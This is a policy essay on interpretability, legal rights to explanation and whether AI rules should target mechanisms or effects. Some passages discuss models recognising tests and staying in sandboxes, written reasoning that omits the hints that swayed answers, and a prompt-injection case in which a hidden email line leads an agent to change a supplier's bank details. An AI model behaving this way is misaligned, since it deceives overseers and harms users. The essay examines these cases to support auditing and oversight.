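In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still listed turning technical progress into policy tools among the field's open problems. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) make bolder proposals in *Interpretability as Alignment*. They want developers to build models that are easier to inspect from the start, with separable parts and "audit hooks" that log which circuits produced each output. Certifiers would repeat standard interventions on every new version, insurers would factor the robustness of safety-critical circuits into their prices, and buyers would require traceability in their contracts.

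Sengupta and colleagues give the example of an auditor who checks that a model's bias-detection circuits become active for every demographic group. This is a weak test of discrimination because the model could still reject qualified women while those circuits were active. An auditor would discover that more quickly by counting whom the model rejects. They also acknowledge that some of the tools don't yet work on frontier models, that designing models for inspection reduces their capability somewhat, and that convincing but false explanations, which they call "explanation theater", could undermine audits. An insurer who priced coverage for GPT-2 based on its circuits would first have to decide whether to rely on the early layers or the late ones.

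A cheaper alternative to the logging requirement is for developers to keep each version of the weights and the full text of an incident. The weights and the input determine a model's activations almost completely, so the developer can recompute the activations later. Investigators could then use whatever methods exist by the time of the inquiry.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) looks further ahead, to government agencies that use AI to make decisions. If interpretability worked, a court might be able to check whether an AI system's reasoning followed the statute, which it can't do by inspecting an official's brain. The paper concedes that current techniques give limited insight into large models, so its argument doesn't justify relaxing the existing checks on agencies now.

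In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that people need to understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. He set his company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of Sharkey's co-authors, responded to such hopes in a 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He expected neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to give high confidence about systems far more capable than people, and recommended using both as layers of a larger defence.

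Amodei and Nanda disagree about how reliable the methods can become, and Nanda's doubts look well founded on the evidence available in late 2026. Barez and colleagues still see a clear gap between explaining a mechanism in a model and guaranteeing that the model is safe. The disagreement matters less for legislation than it seems, because Amodei also thought it too early to make companies examine their models in this way. He favoured requiring them to disclose how they use interpretability. Requiring disclosure is worthwhile even if Nanda is right, because it would reveal which safety claims rest on evidence from inside the model.

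Orgad and colleagues suggest a more practical standard than complete understanding. Interpretability is useful for policy if it lets a regulator do something it otherwise couldn't, with fewer drawbacks than a blunt measure such as pausing deployment. The experiments on test recognition arguably meet this standard already. A regulator who learns that a model recognises most tests can use them to ask which results change when the recognition is suppressed, instead of having to either accept the results or throw them out.

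### Conditions for relying on internal evidence

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model stays in its sandbox for good reasons, and not because it recognises the test. The law should let the developer rely on internal evidence for this claim only if it stated its hypothesis in advance. An autoencoder may have 100,000 features. If a researcher tests them all and accepts any result that would occur by chance 1 time in 1,000, about 100 features will appear to matter even if none does. The developer should therefore tell the regulator beforehand which features it will suppress, how strongly, and how large a rise in escapes would refute the claim. Mahale drafted two abstracts before his main experiment, one for each possible outcome.

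The evidence should also come from causal tests. The developer would suppress the features associated with recognizing tests, suppress random features for comparison, and check that the model kept its ordinary abilities. Otherwise, a model would pass even if it stayed in its sandbox only because the intervention had left it unable to program. Orgad and colleagues add that researchers should compare their method with simpler ones. A regulator should usually prefer a monitor that only reads the model's text if it supports the same conclusion, because a court can check it more easily.

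A second team should then reach the same conclusion using its own reasonable choices of method. Mahale proposes that an explanation is fit to file only if at least a set share of all defensible analyses reach the same conclusion. His most lenient threshold was 80 per cent, but the most common conclusion about GPT-2's circuits reached only 41 per cent. A standards body could raise agreement by prescribing every step, but two auditors who follow the same bad procedure will get the same wrong answer. The body should therefore also test the procedure on models with planted hidden mechanisms. If auditors find 18 of 20 planted mechanisms, finding nothing in a real model is some evidence that it has no mechanisms of those kinds. Auditors have to repeat this work for each new model because a method's accuracy can vary between models. In *Did you lie?*, the same type of probe had a balanced accuracy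 (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest replies) of 0.68 on one model and 0.93 on another.

None of this is possible unless outsiders have access to the model's internals. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) assessed how well it could do AI research. METR had some information from the company and API access, which let it send the model inputs and receive its outputs. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. Such an arrangement can be enough to measure what a model does. But outside evaluators must be able to read the model's activations to check a probe, and to change them to check a suppression experiment. They could do both on the developer's computers, without taking a copy of the weights.

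## Does a duty to explain a decision require describing the mechanism?

Several laws give people a right to an explanation when an AI system's decision affects them. How much that explanation must contain matters for language models, because nobody can yet fully explain how one reaches an answer.

### What the laws require

Under the GDPR, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation uses solely automated means to make a decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects. In most such cases they can also give their own view, contest the decision and have a human review it.

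Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. As the European Commission's *Article 86* sets out, the affected person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it will mainly matter when a human approves the decision.

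Articles 13 and 14 set out what the provider of a high-risk system owes its business customers. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known risks and any information customers need to interpret its output. The instructions need to describe the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider can apparently sell a system with no such ability if customers can still use the output properly. Under Article 14, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the staff who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, and must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A clerk can know that a system misjudges self-employed applicants without knowing anything about how it computes its output.

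The amending regulation on EUR-Lex moved the start of Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* also gives. But the amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

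American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary says the lender must name the factors that actually counted against her, such as the age of a car, even if she can't see what they have to do with credit. The lender need not describe how or why those factors counted against her.

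### A phone contract for €10 a month

The fullest judicial account of the GDPR right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient, but the company provided nothing more, and Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling.

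CK went back to court. The Viennese judge noticed that the information CK had received suggested that her credit was very good, although the actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The information therefore couldn't explain why she had been classed that way.

The judge appointed an expert, who thought CK should get her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also provide a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

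The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The right exists so that people can contest a decision, which they can't do if they don't understand it. So neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

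The Court defines the right to an explanation in terms of procedure and principles, although the preceding paragraph of the judgment refers to explaining "the functioning of the mechanism", which could be read as a demand for a mechanistic description. A statement about what would have changed the result describes a system's behaviour rather than its mechanism. A strict reader could object that the Court offered such a statement only as a way to make the explanation intelligible, and only for profiling like CK's. Even so, it would be odd to require a bank to describe a language model's internal computation when the Court didn't require a full account of a much simpler credit score.

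The Court also held that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining its decisions, so a bank can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody understands neural networks. If it can't find out which facts about an applicant affected the outcome, it will struggle to use the model lawfully for fully automated decisions.

A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming trade secrets, either. If it thinks an explanation would reveal its secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant can see. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) stresses that EU law overrides national rules that automatically exclude access to trade secrets. An authority may therefore see the formula and the comparison scores while CK gets a few sentences. This seems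 sensible, since the authority has staff who can check the formula and scores.

### A refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank uses a language model with 70 billion parameters to read loan applications and output "approve" or "refuse". The model outputs "refuse" for an applicant who takes home €2,400 a month, pays €600 a month on existing debts and has been in her job for eight months.

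The bank could give her the full computation. If her application is 3,000 tokens, the model needs about 4.2 × 10^14 operations to process it, and reading them at one a second would take 13 million years. An auditor wouldn't read them either, but would want everything needed to repeat them, including the weights, the exact text of the application, the bank's instructions and the settings for picking tokens. The auditor could then change any fact in the application and run the model again.

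The bank could instead do this itself and tell her which changes would have reversed the refusal. Because the model's answers are partly random, the bank should run each version many times. Suppose these are the results.

| Application | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As she filed it | 97 |
| Income of €2,600 instead of €2,400 | 95 |
| Two years in her job instead of eight months | 90 |
| Debt payments of €450 instead of €600 | 8 |

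The bank can now write that she would probably have got the loan if her debt payments had been €450 a month. This is the most useful explanation for her because she can respond by paying off a credit card, or by pointing out that the bank has counted a loan she repaid in March.

One weakness of this test is that the bank chooses which changes to try. If it never changes the postcode, it won't discover that the same application succeeds from a richer district. An auditor should therefore choose some of the changes and try them on hundreds of applications. Changing one fact at a time can also miss a real reason. If the applicant's debts and her short employment had each been enough for a refusal, changing either alone would have made no difference. If the model had refused the original application in only 55 of 100 runs, the honest explanation would be that she was largely unlucky, and she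 would have a strong case for having her application reconsidered.

The easiest option is to prompt the model to explain its decision and send the applicant the output. That explanation can be clear, specific and polite but still mislead her. Suppose it gives her short employment history as the reason. If she believes this, waits 16 months and applies again with the same debts, the model will still reject her nine times out of ten.

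### How often stated reasons leave out the cause

A model's stated reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem among the ways AI agents fail. Researchers can test for it without looking inside the model, by introducing something that influences its answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

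*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. They then checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is honest.

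In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied hiring, which is closer to the loan case. They had models screen CVs that differed in signs of the candidate's race and sex. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no indication of this, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have passed the system. Finding the disparity required comparing the interview rates.

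*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. METR used hints that a model could exploit only by working through a difficult problem. The model's written reasoning nearly always revealed that it had used the hint, because it needed the writing to reach the answer. This is encouraging for people who monitor agents for elaborate schemes, but it helps a loan applicant less, because a postcode can influence a model's decision without any written reasoning.

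Developers have since replaced all these models, and the rates may be better or worse for current ones. A bank that wants to rely on its model's stated reasons should measure how often those reasons are right for that model on loan applications.

People also invent reasons for their decisions. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant's accent may sincerely believe he rejected her because of her debts, and the law has always tolerated this. But a bank can't have the officer judge the same application 100 times with no memory of the previous attempts. It can do this with a model fairly cheaply, so it has much less excuse for passing on a model's false reason.

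### What an agent did and who approved it

An agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at its work. Testing what would have changed each action would take a lot of effort, because investigators would have to restore the files, websites and accounts the agent was using. But an agent leaves much more evidence to examine than a loan model, which only outputs a decision such as "refuse".

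Suppose a company's agent pays €40,000 to a fraudster. If someone asks why, the model may reply that the invoice matched a purchase order, which could be true and still leave out what went wrong. A good record would contain the email the agent read, including a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details. It would also contain the command that changed them, the payment, and a manager's approval four seconds after the request. Without knowing how the network processed the hidden instruction, an investigator could work out from this record that the company let incoming emails alter payment details and that the manager can't have checked much.

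These attacks, called prompt injection, are a well-known weakness. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attackers succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent running on GPT-4, now an old model. They also report that agents commonly keep poor audit trails, which leaves investigators unable to reconstruct what happened.

The software around the model should write the record, because an agent that writes its own log can leave things out. The record should include the model's version, all its inputs, each command and its result, and what the person who approved an action saw on the screen. Companies will need to keep the record longer than they might expect. The Court of Justice ruled in CK's case more than five years after she had won in Austria, and few companies still run the model they used five years ago.

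Syed and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. A worker who handles 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the record shows that most approvals took two seconds, the company can't credibly claim that a human was in control. An explanation of the AI system's role under Article 86 should also reveal whether the person who signed the decision actually reviewed it.

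A record can establish that the agent read the hidden line before it changed the bank details, but not that the line caused the change. To test that, investigators would have to run the agent again without the line. They would also need behavioural tests to learn how often the agent would make the same mistake, because the record covers only one incident.

### True without being mechanistic

The bank's letter about debt payments would probably satisfy the GDPR as the Court of Justice reads it. A shorter version naming the applicant's debts as the principal reason should satisfy Regulation B. Neither describes a mechanism, and adding one would make the letter worse for the applicant. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for more under Article 86, including the system's purpose and the specific data it used, so that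 people can recognise a violation of their rights. The bank could supply all of that without examining the model's internal workings.

The letter still has to be true. The Court asked for the principles "actually applied", and it held that if the Viennese court confirmed that the actual profiling differed from the result Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, the company would have to explain why. A bank that forwards the reasons its model generates without testing them doesn't know whether they are true. An authority could test them by taking 200 refusal letters, changing each application as described in its letter, and counting how many the model then approves.

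## Should rules be written about how a system works or about what it does?

A bank can explain a refusal honestly by reporting what its model does when someone changes the application. Sengupta and colleagues, who want certifiers to test a model's circuits, would have regulators go further. Few people set out the reasoning behind such proposals in full, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Rules about AI have to hold for conduct that nobody has tested.
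2. To predict untested conduct, people need to know what causes it.
3. They can get that knowledge, and it will stay valid.
4. So rules should rest on knowledge of how systems work.

### Which rules need a prediction?

A regulator who licenses a model has to predict how it will behave in millions of future conversations. Other rules require much less prediction. A court that awards damages for bad medical advice only has to establish what happened. A legislature can require vendors to look up every citation before displaying it, and it doesn't need to forecast how often a model will invent one.

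Under liability rules, a company still has to guess what its model will do before it decides how much to spend on prevention. It can usually guess better than a legislator can, because it has the weights, the engineers and the usage records.

### Do predictions need mechanisms?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that a correlation alone can't establish a cause. Patients who take a drug may recover more often by chance, or because healthier people choose it. To show that the drug works, researchers must establish both the correlation and a mechanism that could account for it. Williamson and three co-authors defend the current version of this view in Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*

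The thesis requires only evidence that a suitable mechanism exists, not a full description of it. A large randomised trial supplies some of that evidence by making other explanations unlikely. Some philosophers reject even this requirement. Jones and colleagues quote Alex Broadbent, who thinks that finding the mechanism is a good goal for causal inference "but a lousy method".

Daniel Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries* is closer to the regulator's problem, because it is about when a finding in one population holds for another. As the cognitive scientist Sean Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, researchers seem to need to know how a substance affects people before they can know that rats are a good stand-in, and then they wouldn't need the rats.

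Steel's solution is to compare only the stages at which the two are most likely to differ. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed them to people to find out which animal humans resemble, so they compared how each species breaks the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the poison extremely effectively, while rats and humans did not, so rats were the better model for humans.

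Regulators use tests to predict how a model will behave in real use, much as researchers use rats to predict effects in people. One likely difference between testing and real use is that the model may recognise a test. Researchers can suppress that recognition and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This checks one of the stages that matter most to the comparison, and it does not require understanding the rest of the network.

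Ignorance of causes can ruin a prediction. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) describes an AI system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays. The system had learned to recognise traces of an emergency-room scanner, whose patients had pneumonia more often. This improved its score on the images researchers had collected, but would make it less accurate at a clinic with a different machine.

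An auditor could discover this fault without examining the network's internals, by scanning the same patients on two scanners and comparing the diagnoses. The scanner is a cause of the diagnosis, just as debt payments were a cause of the refused loan. So predictions often require knowledge of causes, but many of those causes can be observed from outside the system. The argument for mechanism works only if the causes must be internal, and neither Steel nor the pneumonia case shows that they must.

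In *Comparative process tracing*, a mostly admiring review of Steel's book, Russo (2009) adds that doctors usually apply trial results to a wider population without comparing mechanisms.

### Will the knowledge stay valid?

Analysts can't yet agree on which layers of GPT-2 produce a single well-studied behaviour, so it is doubtful that people can learn how a system works. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tested a small part of a separate question, whether such knowledge would last.

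He studied attention heads, the components a network uses to draw on earlier tokens, and looked for heads that attend mainly to the previous token. He used nine versions of each of four small models, which had 14 million to 410 million parameters. The versions of each model shared a design and training data but started from different random seeds. Across the models, such heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The number of steps alone accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly the best head in each model attended to the previous token. The heads' position in the network varied much more, especially between models of different sizes.

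A regulator could therefore expect the next model in this family to develop such a head, but couldn't predict where. This is an easy case, since the behaviour is simple and the models are closely related. Trott concludes that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model holds for another. A statute that named a layer or a circuit might no longer apply if the model were retrained with a different random seed.

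Descriptions of how companies train models can also go out of date. Caputo (2025) warned of serious consequences for rules that assume companies will keep improving models by scaling up pretraining.

A rule may change what it describes. Steel calls such measures structure-altering, and one of his examples is an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Everyone gained at first, but landowners then had to harvest faster, so they rented machines and the labourers lost wages. A rule about a model's internals could go wrong in a similar way. If a regulator penalised an internal signal that accompanies invented citations, developers would train models to suppress the signal, and the models might go on inventing citations without it. Companies can also train a model to pass a behavioural test, but writing new test questions is much easier than finding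 a new signal.

The argument for focusing on mechanisms is therefore a good reason to fund research and to consider mechanistic evidence about a particular model when it exists, but it doesn't yet justify writing mechanisms into statutes.

### An epilepsy drug that nobody can fully explain

Doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work. Researchers discovered the epilepsy drug levetiracetam by giving it to mice that have seizures when they hear loud sounds, according to *Antiepileptic Drug Discovery and Development*. It had failed in two traditional animal tests for such drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1999, and *Presynaptic antiseizure medications* credits a 2004 study with first identifying the protein it binds to, SV2A. In 2017 *Puzzling Out Synaptic Vesicle 2 Family Members Functions* noted that nobody knew whether the drug activates that protein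 or blocks it. By 2025 levetiracetam was the most widely used anti-seizure medication, and *Control of Synaptotagmin‐1 Trafficking by SV2A* still described its mechanism as unknown.

A regulator who had insisted on an explanation would have kept an effective drug from patients for more than 25 years. Trusting an explanation too readily can be worse. Doctors once gave heart patients antiarrhythmic drugs because irregular heartbeats predict sudden death, but a large trial then found that some of the drugs increased deaths. Jones and colleagues also mention aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug to which US regulators gave accelerated approval, largely on mechanistic evidence. Its maker later abandoned it.

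Still, a treatment that nobody can explain can fail unexpectedly when conditions change. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cure scurvy, but the cure kept failing for reasons nobody understood. Boge and Mosig recount that boiling the juice or letting it touch copper made it useless, and that limes worked less well than lemons. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures. Knowing that levetiracetam binds to SV2A was also useful, because it let researchers screen 12,000 compounds for the same binding. They found brivaracetam, which binds 20 times as strongly.

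The comparison between language models and medicines is limited because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and testers have no reliable way to prevent this. In drug trials, researchers hide from patients whether they are getting the real drug, but the drug itself can't detect the trial.

Levetiracetam is also the same molecule it was in 1999, so each new patient adds to the evidence about it. Developers, by contrast, often replace a language model before a controlled study of it is finished.

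Medicine has a similar problem. Austin Bradford Hill, who ran the first modern randomised trial, found that streptomycin helped patients with tuberculosis. According to *Protocol*, a plan for a review of the evidence on face masks, he didn't consider the drug's effectiveness established, because bacteria were known to develop resistance to it. People who attack a model's safeguards also adapt. When they do, a good trial result can stop being valid, and it helps to know why the safeguard worked.

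Knowing a model's mechanisms is therefore more useful in one respect when models are replaced quickly. A regulator who can't repeat a controlled study for every version needs some reason to think the old results still apply, and a mechanism shared by the old and new versions would provide one. But someone would have to check that the new model has it. Meanwhile, regulators can rerun quick tests on each version and keep measuring what happens in use, as drug regulators do after approval.

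### The case for judging effects

Rules about results, which drafters call technology-neutral, tend to last longer than rules about how a system works. The US Copyright Act of 1976 covers copies made by any method "now known or later developed", so courts can apply it to neural networks. The US requirement that lenders give reasons for refusing credit has outlasted several generations of scoring software. By contrast, the OECD's definition of AI needed revision after about four years.

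A technical law can also have this advantage. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and that the European Commission can change the numerical thresholds without a new law.

Rules about effects also address what victims care about. A woman whose chatbot told her to stop taking her heart medicine has the same injury whether the model memorised the advice or made it up. Courts are used to judging effects. The Munich court found against OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics, without deciding how the weights stored them.

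But in a negligence case, courts look beyond the result and ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, which depends on what it could have foreseen. Participants in the roundtable reported by Friedl and Nicholas thought that unexplained outputs make such cases harder, because an error may come from the training data, the fine-tuning or the way someone used the model. With agents, even finding the defendant may be difficult. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, predicts that agents will merge, split and dissolve so quickly that victims won't know which AI harmed them.

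*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for regulating use. They argue that whether an ability is harmful depends on context that a model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. They therefore think the best defences are outside the model, in spam filters, secure browsers and staff training. They favour regulating use over development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers.

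This approach is weakest when nobody can repair the harm. Damages can compensate someone for a wrongly refused loan, but they can't bring back the dead, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $5 million. A precaution that removed the risk for $20 million a year would be worthwhile for society but not for the developer. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the sum insured.

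Narayanan and Kapoor reply that catastrophes of this kind are speculative, and that organisations won't give a system important powers until it has proved reliable in less critical work. The break-ins of 2026 count against the second claim, because the agents were still being tested and nobody had given them access to the systems they hacked.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restricting releases gains little time, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They would rather spend money on protecting hospitals and power grids and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. These are good ideas whatever one thinks of AI, and even *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, allows that their policy conclusions may be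 correct. But a few months can matter a lot to a hospital that is still fixing its software, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government has a poor record of paying for such protection. Where harm would be irreversible, laws based on a system's effects need some rules that apply before the harm occurs, and those rules again depend on a prediction.

### The model, its use or the developer

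Rules that apply beforehand usually target the model, its use or the company that develops it, and each target requires different technical knowledge.

| Target | What might bring someone under the law | What someone has to work out | What the law may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Training compute above 10^26 operations | How to count operations, and when an updated model is a new one | Stolen secrets, sabotage by staff, several small models working together |
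| The use | Using AI in hiring or lending | Which uses are risky, and how far the system influences each decision | Harm during training or testing |
| The developer | Spending over $1 billion a year on advanced AI | The company's accounts, and later its models and procedures | Dangerous models from small firms |

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls compute "relatively straightforward to define, measure, and verify". In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that it will stay so. They ask whether the lost work counts when a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy. They also ask whether the law covers a model that needs less compute because the company used a covered model to discover a more efficient design. They don't think these questions are unanswerable, but each state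 could answer them differently.

Regulating uses of AI often moves the technical burden to people with less technical knowledge, even though it seems to require less of it. In early 2025, Texas considered HB 1709, a bill that would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed an assessment merely to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm selects who sees the post. A court might well have rejected that reading. Their broader complaint, that the bill would have made ordinary businesses answer questions about AI systems that researchers struggle with, is stronger.

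They would therefore regulate large AI developers as whole companies. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, and they think this works because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so the law supervises the whole bank. An AI company resembles a bank because it keeps changing its models and the software around them. Their example of a threshold for regulation is spending $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, which an accountant can check.

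A company that divided its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the rules would be easy to spot, because there are so few frontier developers, and banking and labour law already have tests for common control. A harder objection to answer is that small firms may eventually build dangerous models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this.

Regulating the developer still leaves technical questions. A supervisor has to judge whether a covered company's newest model can help with a weapon, but the legislature no longer has to answer such questions in advance, in a definition that covers every model anyone might build. California's SB 53 already combines the approaches, with a compute threshold for the model, a revenue threshold for the company, and duties that extend to how the company uses its own models. This mixture is untidy, but it seems better than relying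 on any one target.

### Power, labour and discrimination

Some critics think that attention to models distracts from more important problems. Narayanan and Kapoor list entrenched discrimination, job losses, worse working conditions and concentrated power among the risks that matter most if AI is an ordinary technology. These risks come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, so describing a model's weights more accurately would do little to reduce them.

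In the talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali, a policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, makes the point about market power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market, and he compares them to the railroads that once carried 90 per cent of America's coal. He suggests remedies including equal treatment of customers and, if necessary, breaking up the business. Legislators can vote on these without knowing technical details such as what a token is. One participant in the 2023 roundtable similarly worried about the workers who label training data, whose jobs were already precarious.

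The critics are right that a technical framing can narrow a debate. If a hearing on hiring software covers only its error rate, nobody may ask whether employers should rank people this way at all. Standards of evidence can have the same effect. Jones and colleagues describe how a strong preference for randomised trials can lead officials to dismiss affected people's accounts of their own experience. Officials could similarly favour a benchmark score over a warehouse worker's account of taking orders from an algorithm.

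But the people these critics want to protect also suffer when the technical premises are wrong. New York City's hiring audit law was meant to prevent discrimination, but it does little for an applicant if the recruiter's chatbot writes paragraphs instead of scores. A worker with a right to see "the rule" that got her dismissed gets nothing if no programmer wrote one. And if the pneumonia detector fails at a clinic with different machines, the patients there are harmed.

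Some of the critics' own arguments depend on technical facts. The roundtable discussed "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers buy hiring tools built on the same model, so an applicant faces the same bias at each firm. This would be a serious injustice, but it depends on whether the bias remains after each vendor changes the model. Someone would have to test that by sending the same applications to several tools.

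### What counts as harm

Better technical descriptions, such as a measurement of how often a model reveals an address, can't settle what the law should treat as harm. Some of the roundtable's participants wanted to regulate personal data only where its use could cause material harm, such as a higher price for credit. Others replied that people have a right to privacy even when nobody can quantify a loss.

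Averages raise the same difficulty. If a tutoring chatbot raises 90 pupils' marks by 5 points and lowers the 10 weakest pupils' marks by 20, the average rises by 2.5 points. A school should keep the chatbot if it wants the best average, but not if it cares most about its weakest pupils.

A legislature may have to decide what counts as fair even when a model makes no mistakes. Suppose 100 people from each of two districts apply for a loan, and 80 from the richer district would repay it but only 50 from the poorer one. A model that predicted every case correctly would approve 80 applicants from the richer district and 50 from the poorer one. To give both districts the same approval rate, the bank would have to lend to 30 people in the poorer district who would default, refuse 30 in the richer district who would repay, or do some of each. The legislature could not determine from a complete description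 of the model's weights which of these to require, or whether to allow the difference.

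## How much evidence should lawmakers wait for?

A law that applies before anyone is hurt rests on a prediction, and legislators must decide how much evidence that prediction needs. Californians have argued about this since 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models, and the companies that rent them computing power, to take precautions against catastrophic harm.

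### The veto of SB 1047

Pho recounts that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing the state bill. In a letter quoted by Casper and colleagues, they objected that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted any state law to be "based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that it would have applied strict standards to a large model doing a harmless job, while small specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

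That last claim was a prediction, and Newsom offered no data for it. It was reasonable, since better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, but anyone who accepts it also accepts that some forecasts are good enough to act on. Newsom also didn't say what evidence would have persuaded him to sign. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, denied that it lacked an empirical basis and pointed out that AI companies acknowledged the risks. Their admissions are good evidence that well-informed people were worried, but they don't show how likely the harm was.

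### A high standard for rules that are hard to undo

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers had made a more general case for caution in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before legislators adopt "highly committal policy". They didn't define the phrase, but it would presumably include a ban or a licensing system.

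Mistaken rules are harmful partly because they last. Once large companies have hired staff to comply with a rule, they may want to keep the rule because it burdens smaller competitors more. Meanwhile, the technology changes. If California had written a licensing test in 2024, the test would probably have focused on chatbots' answers, but two years later the state's most urgent problem was agents that broke into other companies' systems.

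Bommasani and colleagues would also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of older technology such as a search engine. Without this comparison, a legislature could restrict a model for providing information that people can already find in a library.

Their most useful proposal is a blueprint that would match possible evidence, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to a policy response. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is could still agree on what to do if certain evidence appeared. But the researchers only proposed that someone write it. Casper and colleagues call the paper's milestones "unworkably vague" and point out that the first, a taxonomy of risks, arguably already existed. Without agreement on what counts as enough evidence, a legislator can ask for more research indefinitely.

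### Is the evidence skewed?

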